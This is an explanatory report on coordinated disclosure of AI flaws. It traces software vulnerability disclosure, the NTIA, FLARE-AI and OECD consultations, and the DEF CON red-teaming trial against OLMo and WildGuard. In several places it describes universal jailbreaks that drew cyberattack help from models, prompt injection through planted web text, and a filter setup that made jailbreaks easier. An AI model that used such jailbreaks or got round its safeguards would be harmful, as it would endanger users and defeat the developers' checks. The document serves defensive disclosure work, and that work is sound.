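# Coordinating the Disclosure of AI Flaws: What Expert Consultations Across Academia, Industry and Government Produce

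## How software flaws are disclosed, and what changes with AI

Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws means reporting a fault in an AI system to the people who can fix it, passing the report to anyone else the fault affects, and deciding when to tell the public. An AI flaw is, roughly, anything about a system that lets it break a policy meant to protect safety or security or to prevent some other undesirable effect. Examples include a chatbot that gives weapons advice when a user words the request cleverly enough, and a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Since 2024, academic researchers, AI developers, security coordinators and government officials have held a series of consultations on how people should report these flaws, usually starting from how the software industry handles security bugs.

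Security professionals call that practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Under CVD, the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for decades. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a process in which someone finds a vulnerability and keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until no actions or people remain.

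### One bug, step by step

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a web package that lets users export a report and sort it by column. A researcher notices that the package passes the sort setting to its database without checking it, so anyone on the internet could enter database commands there and read the customer records. Programmers call this very common flaw SQL injection. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) sets out what should happen next for software written in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

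The researcher reports the flaw to the maintainers in private. The maintainers should acknowledge the report within a few days, even if they have nothing to add yet, because a researcher who hears nothing may get frustrated and publish the flaw.

The recipient then triages reports, sorting them by validity, urgency and responsible team. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers to treat a report as a claim and to ask what the weakness is, who can trigger it and from where, what an attacker would gain, and which versions have it. The sorting bug is alarming because any anonymous visitor can access the whole database. Many other reports turn out to be duplicates, real bugs that don't affect security, or complaints about something the software does by design. The maintainers also try the attack themselves, using an isolated machine because the researcher's demonstration code comes from a stranger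 and is designed to break software.

Meanwhile the bug is under embargo, the agreed period in which a reported flaw stays secret while the vendor fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, put the customary length at a few months, and Tom's Hardware, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), gives 90 days as the usual figure. An embargo is easy to break, since one public code change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" reveals the flaw. GitHub, which hosts the code for many of these projects, has no field for an embargo date on its advisory form, so the maintainers and the reporter agree on the date in conversation and keep to it themselves.

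The maintainers write the fix in a private copy of the code. They start by writing a test that fails on the faulty version, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the package, and may ask the researcher to check the fix.

On release day, the maintainers first release the corrected version and then publish an advisory, a notice that explains the bug, lists the versions that have it and names the version to move to. The advisory should follow within minutes or hours, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out the bug before users have been warned. Errors in the list can also block safe versions, because Composer, the program that installs PHP packages, by default will not select any version on it. In April 2026, according to the PHP Foundation, GitHub widened the version ranges in an advisory for a testing package called PHPUnit, and overnight every older version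 could no longer be installed, including a series that never had the bug.

Users still have to install the fix, and many are slow to do so. CERT/CC therefore counts six phases (discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, deployment) and puts deployment after the public announcement. In practice, phases that CERT/CC describes as sequential can happen out of order or repeat, for instance when every company that receives a report has to validate it again.

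### Coordinators, CVE numbers and bounties

The sorting bug had one obvious recipient, who answered. Often the vendor doesn't answer, or the bug is in a component that dozens of products share. In those cases a coordinator can help. CERT/CC has done this work since its founding in 1988, with a charter that made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities and a go-between for the experts working on them. It receives reports, brokers fixes among the affected vendors, manages the embargo and publishes an advisory at the end. It is useful because it is neutral. No single vendor controls the case, so none can bury it. CERT/CC can't compel anyone to act, and its guide disclaims any authority to say how things ought to be done.

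Everyone handling a vulnerability also needs to know they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, managed by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, has given publicly known vulnerabilities standard numbers since 1999. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the system that developed around the list. Outside organizations can issue numbers for their own area, and MITRE handles appeals. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database names the product in a standard form, classifies the type of weakness, and scores its severity. The PHP Foundation warns maintainers that requesting a CVE number through GitHub takes weeks and that they should never delay a fix to wait for one.

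A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a bounty as a sign that a vendor's handling of reports has matured, and notes that some vendors use outside companies to help run their programs. The money gives finders a reason to report to the vendor, but it also gives the vendor some influence over the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, complain that bounties increasingly come with non-disclosure agreements, which, unlike embargoes, may have no end date.

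Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this order a "hard-won compromise" after a long struggle between researchers and vendors. A researcher who publishes at once gives attackers the flaw before users have a fix, while a vendor who is told privately, with no deadline, can leave the report unaddressed for years. Keeping the flaw secret for a limited time gives each side part of what it wants. According to CERT/CC, most vendors and researchers in traditional computing have now settled into a reasonable rhythm, though vendors new to the process still go through something like the stages of grief. The compromise can still fail, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They present the episode as a warning about legal threats and broken promises.

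### What AI changes

Much of the existing disclosure process applies unchanged to AI products, because they run on ordinary code. Cattell and colleagues point to CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three software libraries that machine learning relies on. A bug in one of these libraries is like the sorting bug, but flaws in the model itself are harder to fit into the process.

A model's behavior is probabilistic, so the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next, and everybody expects some errors. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show how this complicates triage. A user who reports one junk email that got through has told the vendor almost nothing, and even thousands of such reports might lead only to an update of the training data. A simple method for getting past the filter, however, is worth reporting. There is no clear line between these cases, because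 some outputs are unacceptable even once and others matter only in large numbers. The sorting bug either exposes the database or it doesn't, but a vendor can answer a valid report about a model by saying that the system is within its normal error rate, and an outsider may be unable to check. Many developers also run their models on their own servers and change them without a visible version number, so a person who reports a problem may be unable to show afterwards that it existed.

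AI flaws are also fixed differently. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer may have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose. These fixes can be partial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request) in two of the four leading models tested, all from combinations of simple public techniques. Blocking one presumably leaves most of the others working. Google has said that such problems need long-term, cross-disciplinary work and that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Providers of hosted models can often get a fix to most customers quickly, an advantage CERT/CC notes for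 online services in general. But an embargo has no clear end date if nobody can tell when the flaw is fixed.

One flaw can also affect many companies' models. In an extreme case, CERT/CC issued a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who tailors the input can make any such classifier give a wrong answer. It is unclear whom a coordinator should notify, because the inventors of the method can't repair other people's products and no one has a list of the products that use it. Shared components cause a similar problem in ordinary software, but there a coordinator may be able to find out who ships the component. Jailbreaks that transfer from one company's model to another's also pose this problem, but it is easier to handle because the companies are few and well known.

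Finally, many of the harms are not security breaches. The CVE program defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor certifies as free of demographic bias, but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. No one has breached the system, but the people in that group need to know, the developer deserves a chance to fix the problem, and the auditor should test more widely next time. Even flaws closer to security fit the CVE list poorly. As of 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries that MITRE recognized for machine learning systems. They also describe a method of evading Cylance's malware detector that received a CERT/CC notice but no CVE number.

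Cattell and colleagues were arguing for a new disclosure system, so they had reason to stress the differences. CERT/CC, which has run the old system for longer than anyone, holds a milder version of the same view. It says the assumption that a product's vendor is best placed to fix a problem may not hold for at least some AI problems.

### Flaws in AI and bugs found by AI

People use "AI vulnerability disclosure" for two different problems: flaws in AI systems and software bugs found by AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides an example of each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got the model to provide cyberattack assistance. In the same summer, the security firm Calif used the model to find a critical bug in PHP, which has to be fixed in PHP's code, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. OpenAI handles the two problems separately. Its *Outbound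 coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers bugs it finds in other people's software, including any found by AI agents, while outsiders who find certain dangerous jailbreaks in OpenAI's models go through a bounty program.

The PHP case put every step of the old process under strain. According to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026), Calif reported the bug on August 11, PHP's maintainers confirmed on August 15 that the attack worked, and the fix came out on October 21. An embargo protects users only if no one hostile finds the bug before the fix is released. By August 19 a second security firm, Wiz, had independently found a way in. People did part of this work alongside AI. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a consultant says that a human at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar older bug, and PHP's maintainers had noticed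 signs of the underlying problem in 2024 without finding a way to exploit it.

The embargo nearly held, but on October 20 the CVE numbers began to circulate online and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day, according to Mynavi News's *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). About half an hour after they announced the change, Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack, and copies spread even though Calif took it down. Chainguard, a company with an advance copy of the fix, then published its corrected builds more than six hours before the new release time. One of the people who leaked the numbers, a self-employed consultant, apologized and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed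 break-ins, though earlier ones may still come to light.

AI-driven bug hunting also overwhelms the people who triage reports. @IT, in *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), reports that from July 2026 PHP's maintainers published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. People who receive reports about AI models may well face the same problem. But finding software bugs faster does not settle whether a biased hiring tool has a reportable flaw, or who should be told about a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. Those questions concern flaws in AI systems, the subject of the consultations since 2024.

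### Why no single party can settle the rules

The diagram in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* connects reporters, vendors, coordinators and deployers because each has knowledge or abilities the others lack. Finders know the flaw, and can publish if they lose patience. Only the developer can retrain the model. Deployers, the organizations that build products on a model or use them, know where it is in service and can switch it off, as the Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services did with their websites during the PHP scare. A coordinator can talk to competing companies at once, but only governments can make them act. Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt CVD. But officials who write such rules still need the other groups' help to set sensible deadlines and define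 a usable report. A developer that wrote the rules alone would be judging complaints about its own product, and finders who wrote them alone couldn't oblige anyone to reply. Some of the guidance for software came from these groups working together. When the CERT guide first came out in 2017, CyberScoop reported that a multistakeholder process at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had already published a guide to coordinated disclosure.

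## Who is consulted, how, and what the processes deliver

### The software precedent

The NTIA process is the closest precedent for the AI consultations, and it is unusually well documented. In March 2015 the agency asked the public which cybersecurity problems companies, researchers and civil society organizations could usefully work on together. After reading 35 comments, it chose the long-running dispute between researchers and vendors over vulnerability disclosure. Vendors worried about early publication and the cost of handling every report.

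NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Promote Collaboration on Vulnerability Research Disclosure* (2015), the official notice of the first meeting, sets out the rules. Anyone could attend, including the press, and people who couldn't travel could watch a webcast and join in by phone. Participants would choose what to produce and work by consensus toward voluntary principles. NTIA promised that the process would not lead to a regulation or a law. It planned to judge success by how far participants adopted the findings in their own organizations, which is a harder test than publishing a document and a fair one for the AI consultations too.

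The participants met in person four times between September 2015 and November 2016, with many calls and drafting sessions in between. NTIA (2015) posted the raw notes of its December meeting, so outsiders could read even half-formed ideas. For example, some participants wanted insurers to require any company buying cyber insurance to have a disclosure program. Three working groups did most of the writing, and NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) announced a document from each on December 15, 2016.

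*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, by the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, reports a survey of 414 security researchers and 285 technology companies. Of the researchers, 92% said they generally coordinated with vendors in some way, and 60% said fear of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. Only 15% expected to be paid. The group promoted the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that respondents probably knew more about disclosure than most people in their fields. The 92% is therefore likely too high for researchers in general. Still, the survey gave researchers and companies some evidence about each other, where before they had relied mostly on old grievances.

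The second group wrote for companies new to the subject, such as carmakers and makers of medical devices. The NTIA Safety Working Group's *Early Stage Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Template* (2016) shows them how to write a disclosure policy that can fit on one page and includes an example from an invented company, ACME Corp. ACME promises to answer a report within two business days and lists the conditions under which it won't sue the sender. The law firm Wiley criticized the template in *Vulnerability Disclosure Programs; Device Makers Take Note* for ignoring what a program costs a company internally, including the staff needed to manage reports. The template does advise companies to start with a few products so that reports don't overwhelm them, but this gives managers little help in setting a budget.

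The third group worked with the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, on bugs that affect many vendors at once. This work continued after the meetings stopped. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* describes the 2020 update of FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. Having a permanent organization own the text helped. Participants had worried about ownership during the process, and *Commerce Dept. vulnerability disclosure effort grapples with industry ownership, next steps* (Higgins, 2016) quotes one of them as saying, "It's up to us to drive adoption."

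### From a workshop to a paper with 34 authors

The AI work began with a much shorter and more selective event. On October 28, 2024, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a four-and-a-half-hour online workshop on third-party evaluation, which is testing by people who have no contract with the developer. Invited speakers from universities, companies, civil society and government gave talks and sat on panels about how evaluators work in practice, how to design evaluations, and law and policy.

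The organizers posted a recording and wrote up the conclusions themselves. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, lists calls for legal protections, standardized evaluation practices and better terminology. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the main conclusions as "areas of agreement among many speakers". This careful wording describes weaker agreement than NTIA's consensus rule required. The organizers had chosen the speakers, who had no draft to object to if they disagreed.

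Some of the participants then wrote a position paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 with 34 authors. Two of them, Cohen and Sherrets, say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the paper "builds on these conversations" at the workshop. The lead authors, Shayne Longpre of MIT and Ruth Appel of Stanford, summarize its three proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. First, researchers should follow a checklist for good-faith testing and send their findings in a standard format, the AI Flaw Report. Second, developers should offer a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith under stated rules, and should run reporting programs with bounties that cover more than security. Third, a new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to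 everyone the flaw affects.

The paper has authors from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models for other developers) and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or any government agency. An employee's signature doesn't commit the employer, so having an author from Google shows that someone there agreed with the proposals but is weak evidence of what Google will do.

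Some of the authors' organizations also stand to gain from the paper's advice. Longpre and Appel recommend platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence for receiving reports, and people from all three helped write the paper. I don't take this as a reason to reject the advice, since these organizations know more than almost anyone about running such programs. But it makes the paper a weak guide to what a developer paying for the service would think.

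A position paper can show that its authors agree, because each of them has accepted the text, but not how many people declined to join. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says the proposal "can't just be a framework on paper", and the article reports plans for a prototype reporting website and talks with partners about piloting the coordination center.

### How the FLARE-AI consultation worked

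The website plan led to FLARE-AI, an open-source form that prepares one flaw report for several recipients. Its designers, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. They showed each expert an early version and collected written answers as well as comments in repeated design discussions. The questions fell into six groups:

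- what information the form should collect, and what was missing or unnecessary
- whether people should answer in free text or pick from a list, and which system of categories to use
- what instructions to give, in what order to ask the questions, and which answers to require
- how earlier answers could shorten the rest of the form
- how recipients wanted reports to reach them, for instance by email or directly into their own software
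- any other advice from the expert's work finding or receiving flaws

Nobody had to answer all six. The designers asked each expert only the questions relevant to that person's work.

Security researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) also used the prototype form to report real flaws they had found earlier. I find this part of the method the most convincing, because people filling in a form run into problems they might never think of in a discussion. The participants found ambiguous terms, questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and a file upload with no space to explain what the file was. Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems as they went. The sessions can't show whether the form will lead more people to report flaws, and the designers leave that question to future research.

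Longpre and colleagues break down the 49 experts as follows:

| Type of organization | Experts | Organizations |
|---|---:|---|
| Universities | 14 | Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern |
| AI developers | 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere, Hugging Face |
| Incident databases and risk repositories | 6 | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, AI Incident Database, MIT AI Risk Repository |
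| AI safety organizations | 5 | Humane Intelligence, Thorn, AI Village, Frontier Model Forum |
| Coordination bodies | 4 | CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE |
| Bug bounty platforms | 3 | HackerOne, Bugcrowd |
| Others | 8 | OECD, Partnership on AI, MLCommons, Center for AI and Digital Policy, UL Research Institutes, RAND, IBM Research |
| **Total** | **49** | **32 organizations** |

This is a good list of people who send or receive technical reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, both absent from the position paper, each supplied two experts. Developers may have been slightly better represented than the table suggests, because the Frontier Model Forum, listed among the safety organizations, is an industry association of large AI companies.

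Other groups were barely represented. The only participant from a national government agency came from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. No hospital, bank, school or public service represented deployers, and no ordinary users were consulted. When academic researchers asked whether the form was for everyday users or for experts, the designers decided that it should serve both, so they designed it partly for people they had not consulted. A job applicant marked down by a biased hiring tool might describe the problem very differently from a red-teamer, and might not know that an AI system was involved.

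Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organizations. None of the seven developers is Chinese. They suggest that the international frameworks they drew on, which dozens of countries have approved, provide "some international validation". This seems a weak substitute for wider consultation, because a government can approve a general framework without anyone in that country having tried to report a flaw through this form.

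### Is there a consensus?

The team released a demo of the form in July 2026. In the announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote that they had "built consensus" between those who report flaws and those who receive them through workshops and consultations, and called FLARE-AI "the result of that consensus".

I don't think the evidence shows a consensus among the 49 experts. There was no reported vote or other measure of agreement, and because each expert answered only some of the questions, many may never have considered the points that divided the others. Longpre and colleagues do list disagreements and describe how they resolved each one. Reporters wanted a short form while recipients wanted detail, so the team required a few answers and made the rest optional. Some experts wanted a separate form for each company's systems,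 but the team built a single form that adapts to the system selected.

FLARE-AI's developers departed from the advice they received on child sexual abuse material in at least one respect. Child safety organizations recommended sending the evidence to the proper authorities while still allowing a report without the illegal material to go through FLARE-AI. The form, as described, blocks these reports entirely and tells the person where to go instead. This may well be the safer choice.

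By my count from the table and the author list, 12 of the 32 organizations consulted also supplied authors for the paper. Those 12 account for 23 of the 49 experts, who may include some of the authors themselves. The three projects also share people. Longpre helped organize the 2024 workshop, led the 2025 paper with Appel, and then led FLARE-AI, on which Appel also worked. Their similar conclusions are therefore not very surprising, and are weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated groups would be.

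There are good reasons to involve the people who will have to use a reporting form in its design. Developers asked for it to include the reporter's country because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Coordination bodies wanted to know whether the reporter had already told anyone else, to avoid repeating work. An early version had a field labeled "policy violations", which seemed to imply that the reporter was admitting to one, so the designers added the word "potential". Neutral outsiders would probably have missed most of this. Organizations that helped design a form also have more reason to accept reports in its format.

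Advice of this kind may be all that the designers of a form need, since details such as a drop-down menu don't require unanimity. I would worry more if people cited the 49 experts as supporting a particular answer to harder questions, such as how long a flaw should stay secret. Researchers and developers have opposing interests on that question, and six groups of questions about a form can't reconcile them. Even in NTIA's much more open process, the Awareness and Adoption Group thanked CERT/CC, Microsoft, SAP and others for their contributions but added that its report might not represent the views of individual contributors.

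By July 2026, FLARE-AI had begun to meet NTIA's test of adoption. According to Longpre and colleagues, several of the organizations consulted had committed to connecting their systems to it, but Zhu and colleagues said the demo was so far delivering reports to only a few.

### The OECD's more formal process

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, took a different approach to writing a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drafted the framework, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with the help of an expert group set up in January 2023. Its scope is narrower than FLARE-AI's. It covers incidents, which have already caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to incidents.

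The group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, two US government bodies and a Slovenian research institute. The experts reviewed drafts at four meetings in 2024, and the OECD's working party on AI governance discussed the text that June. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, formally approved it on December 13, 2024. The OECD framework therefore has a recorded decision by a body with defined members, which the position paper and FLARE-AI lack.

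The named contributors also differ from FLARE-AI's. They include officials from India, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye, and trade unions, business and civil society each gave input through a standing advisory body. Decathlon, the sports retailer, supplied an expert and is closer to being a deployer than almost anyone in FLARE-AI's table. Governments are well represented, but people who find or repair flaws are not. The list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC or a bug bounty platform.

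Perset and colleagues also published a rule for choosing what a report should contain. They started from four existing systems and found 88 possible items of information, such as the date of an incident or the industry in which it happened. They kept any item that appeared in at least three of the four systems, which gave them 10. They then added 19 that they judged to provide essential details missing from the first 10. Seven of the 29 items are mandatory.

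The rule makes the process only somewhat easier to check. Three of the four systems belong to the OECD: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls and its AI Incidents Monitor. An item could therefore qualify without appearing in any outside system. The other 19 items, almost two thirds of the total, depend on judgment. I trust the 29 items more as a list that officials from many countries could accept than as the product of a neutral formula.

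This group overlapped with the American researchers. Sean McGregor, of the organization behind the AI Incident Database, and Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes contributed to the OECD framework and later to FLARE-AI, and two of the 49 experts came from the OECD. The overlap probably helps the two formats fit together, but it also means that fairly few people are shaping both.

Formal approval doesn't oblige any country to use the framework. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it and allow them to adapt it to their own laws. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, already use it to share information internally.

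### What the processes produce

These processes have produced several kinds of output, and each needs something different from other people before it has any effect:

| Kind | Example | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper | *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* | Developers, funders or officials take up a proposal |
| Template | The NTIA Safety Working Group's policy for ACME Corp; the AI Flaw Report | A company or a researcher copies it and fills it in |
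| Tool | FLARE-AI | People use it, and recipients accept the reports |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosing software vulnerabilities | Organizations follow it, or a customer or regulator requires it |
| Bill text | H.R. 9333 in the US House of Representatives | Congress passes it |

The OECD framework is between a template and a standard. Governments have approved it as a common benchmark, but it mostly describes what data a report should contain, and anyone building a reporting system can change which items are mandatory.

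The templates are the easiest to adopt. A company can copy ACME's promise not to sue without waiting for its competitors, and a researcher can send an AI Flaw Report to a developer that has never heard of the position paper. The Disclosure Coordination Center is the hardest, because someone has to fund and run it, and it is of little use until competing developers trust it with reports about their own products. So some of the position paper's three proposals could be adopted without the others, even though the same 34 people signed all of them.

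Formal standards take longer, and none of the AI processes described here has produced one. The software consultation had an advantage because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already published a standard on vulnerability disclosure in 2014, and NTIA wanted participants to build on such existing work. Longpre and colleagues say that ISO and ETSI, a European standards body, are still developing standards for reporting AI flaws. They have made FLARE-AI's code open and modular so that its questions and categories can change when those standards are published.

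## What counts as a reportable AI flaw

FLARE-AI's form depends on four terms, which Longpre and colleagues define roughly as follows:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviors that let an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects |
| Incident | A real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation |
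| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (a safety engineer's word) |
| Vulnerability | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (a security professional's word, used for threats to software) |

"Flaw" is the broadest term. It covers problems with or without an attacker, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

The definitions of hazard and vulnerability are almost identical, and differ mainly in which profession uses the word. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a common medicine. A safety engineer would call this a hazard. If a stranger could cause the error by planting text on a web page the chatbot reads, a security professional would call it a vulnerability. Once a patient takes the wrong dose, it is an incident. In ordinary security usage, a vulnerability is something a person could exploit. The written definition of vulnerability implies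 this only by mentioning threats, though the FLARE-AI form includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

What a person calls a problem affects where they can report it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer to security researchers accept vulnerabilities, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts security incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts vulnerabilities and hazards. Someone who considers the wrong dose a hazard may therefore find that most of these forms don't accept it. Security researchers noticed that FLARE-AI's form also mixed up the terms, using "vulnerability" in the instructions for reproducing a problem and "flaw" everywhere else.

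### Judging a system by its developer's description

The CVE program's definition of a vulnerability doesn't cover a model that is biased but hasn't been breached. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a parallel process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior that the model's stated intent and scope don't cover.

Intent is the developer's statement of what the system is for and how well it should perform. Scope sets the limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year. The developer writes both into a model card, a document describing the model. Under this proposal, the card must cover the whole system, including any filters around the model. For example, the developer of an image generator might state that its pictures of people in various careers match US demographics, a claim that outsiders can test.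 Another developer might release a language model with no protections and say so, in which case a successful jailbreak is expected behavior.

This approach lets people argue about a biased answer without first agreeing on what fairness means in general. But the developer writes the standard, and if the card is vague, a reporter has nothing specific to cite. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's long card for Llama 2 with the card for Mistral's base model, which they consider too sparse for their process.

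"Coordinating the Disclosure of AI Flaws" offers two remedies, one of which is a "common use" clause. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its developer never listed, that use goes into the model card and people can report problems with it. The clause leaves the threshold blank ("X% of users or Y number of deployments"), and an outsider would struggle to show that a use had passed any threshold, because developers hold the usage data.

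The other remedy is an independent panel. The vendor first checks that the reporter's samples show the behavior, then decides whether the behavior violates the card. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to the panel. If the vendor argues that the samples are unrepresentative, the panel can ask to see the vendor's own data, in confidence if necessary. This matters most for bias, where a few bad outputs could reflect a real pattern or selective reporting.

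Longpre and colleagues cite this work for their definition, but theirs includes "implicit" policies and so doesn't require a written standard. A developer therefore can't avoid reports by leaving its model card empty, though the people who receive the reports have to work out what the unwritten policy was.

### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell and colleagues' proposal had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, Generative Red Team 2, in which 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days. The organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

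The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a model meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. The organizers put claims in the model card that no system could meet, to give participants plenty to report. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how OLMo compares with other models.

Participants had to show that a problem was important, was supported by evidence and contradicted the documentation. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. The judges compared each report to a small scientific paper that needed peer review. They sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without evidence of a wider pattern.

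Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes. At the event McGregor and colleagues describe, however, the judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner on OLMo's safety program. Volunteers helped participants argue their side. So the event was a good test of how a willing developer handles reports, but it showed little about whether an outside panel could overrule an unwilling developer.

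The judges also changed the rules as they went. One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that produced harmful answers, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for demonstrating a systematic failure. The $50 award attracted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying it for them by the end of the day. This frustrated the engineer again, but after several conversations with the judges he won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

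Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card seemed to support every common use of a language model, which could include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the judges edited the card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues say the change substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had made up.

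That seems optimistic. Cattell and colleagues give no evidence that people read a model card before asking a legal question, and editing the card doesn't stop the model from answering. The whole approach also has a weakness, since a developer can stop a flaw from counting as one by rewriting the document that defines it. The common-use clause might bring legal advice back into scope, but they don't say whether it applies to a use that the developer has expressly ruled out.

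The trial also showed why the card should describe the whole system. While reviewing reports, the judges discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see the setting.

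Judging the reports also required knowledge that a security team may lack, such as whether a chemical formula describes something dangerous or illegal. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organization unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

### The argument for a broad scope

FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, except child sexual abuse material. The argument for this broad scope is that AI causes harms other than security breaches, and that reporters often can't tell which category their problem belongs to.

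Few people dispute the harms. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post about a program that excludes jailbreaks, acknowledges that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". Defenders of a narrow scope reply that a serious problem can still belong with a team other than security. Google sends copyright complaints to a separate channel, for example. So the seriousness of the harms supports a broad scope only if the other channels work badly or don't exist.

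There is good evidence that reporters struggle to classify problems. Longpre and colleagues found that scope often remained unclear even after a careful reading of the rules, and that OpenAI had several reporting routes for the same kind of problem. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing routes. Reporters can learn, as the security engineer at DEF CON did, but he had judges in the same room for two days. Most people who notice something wrong with a chatbot won't have that kind of help.

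A broad scope moves the work of sorting reports from the reporter to the recipient. Bug bounty platforms told FLARE-AI's designers that safety, privacy and ethical problems need different expertise from security bugs. To reduce this work, FLARE-AI uses reporters' answers to factual questions, such as whether harm has already happened, to direct each report. This should help because people can often answer such questions without knowing what a hazard is, but it can't help a company that has nobody to read the reports.

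### Google's argument for a narrow scope

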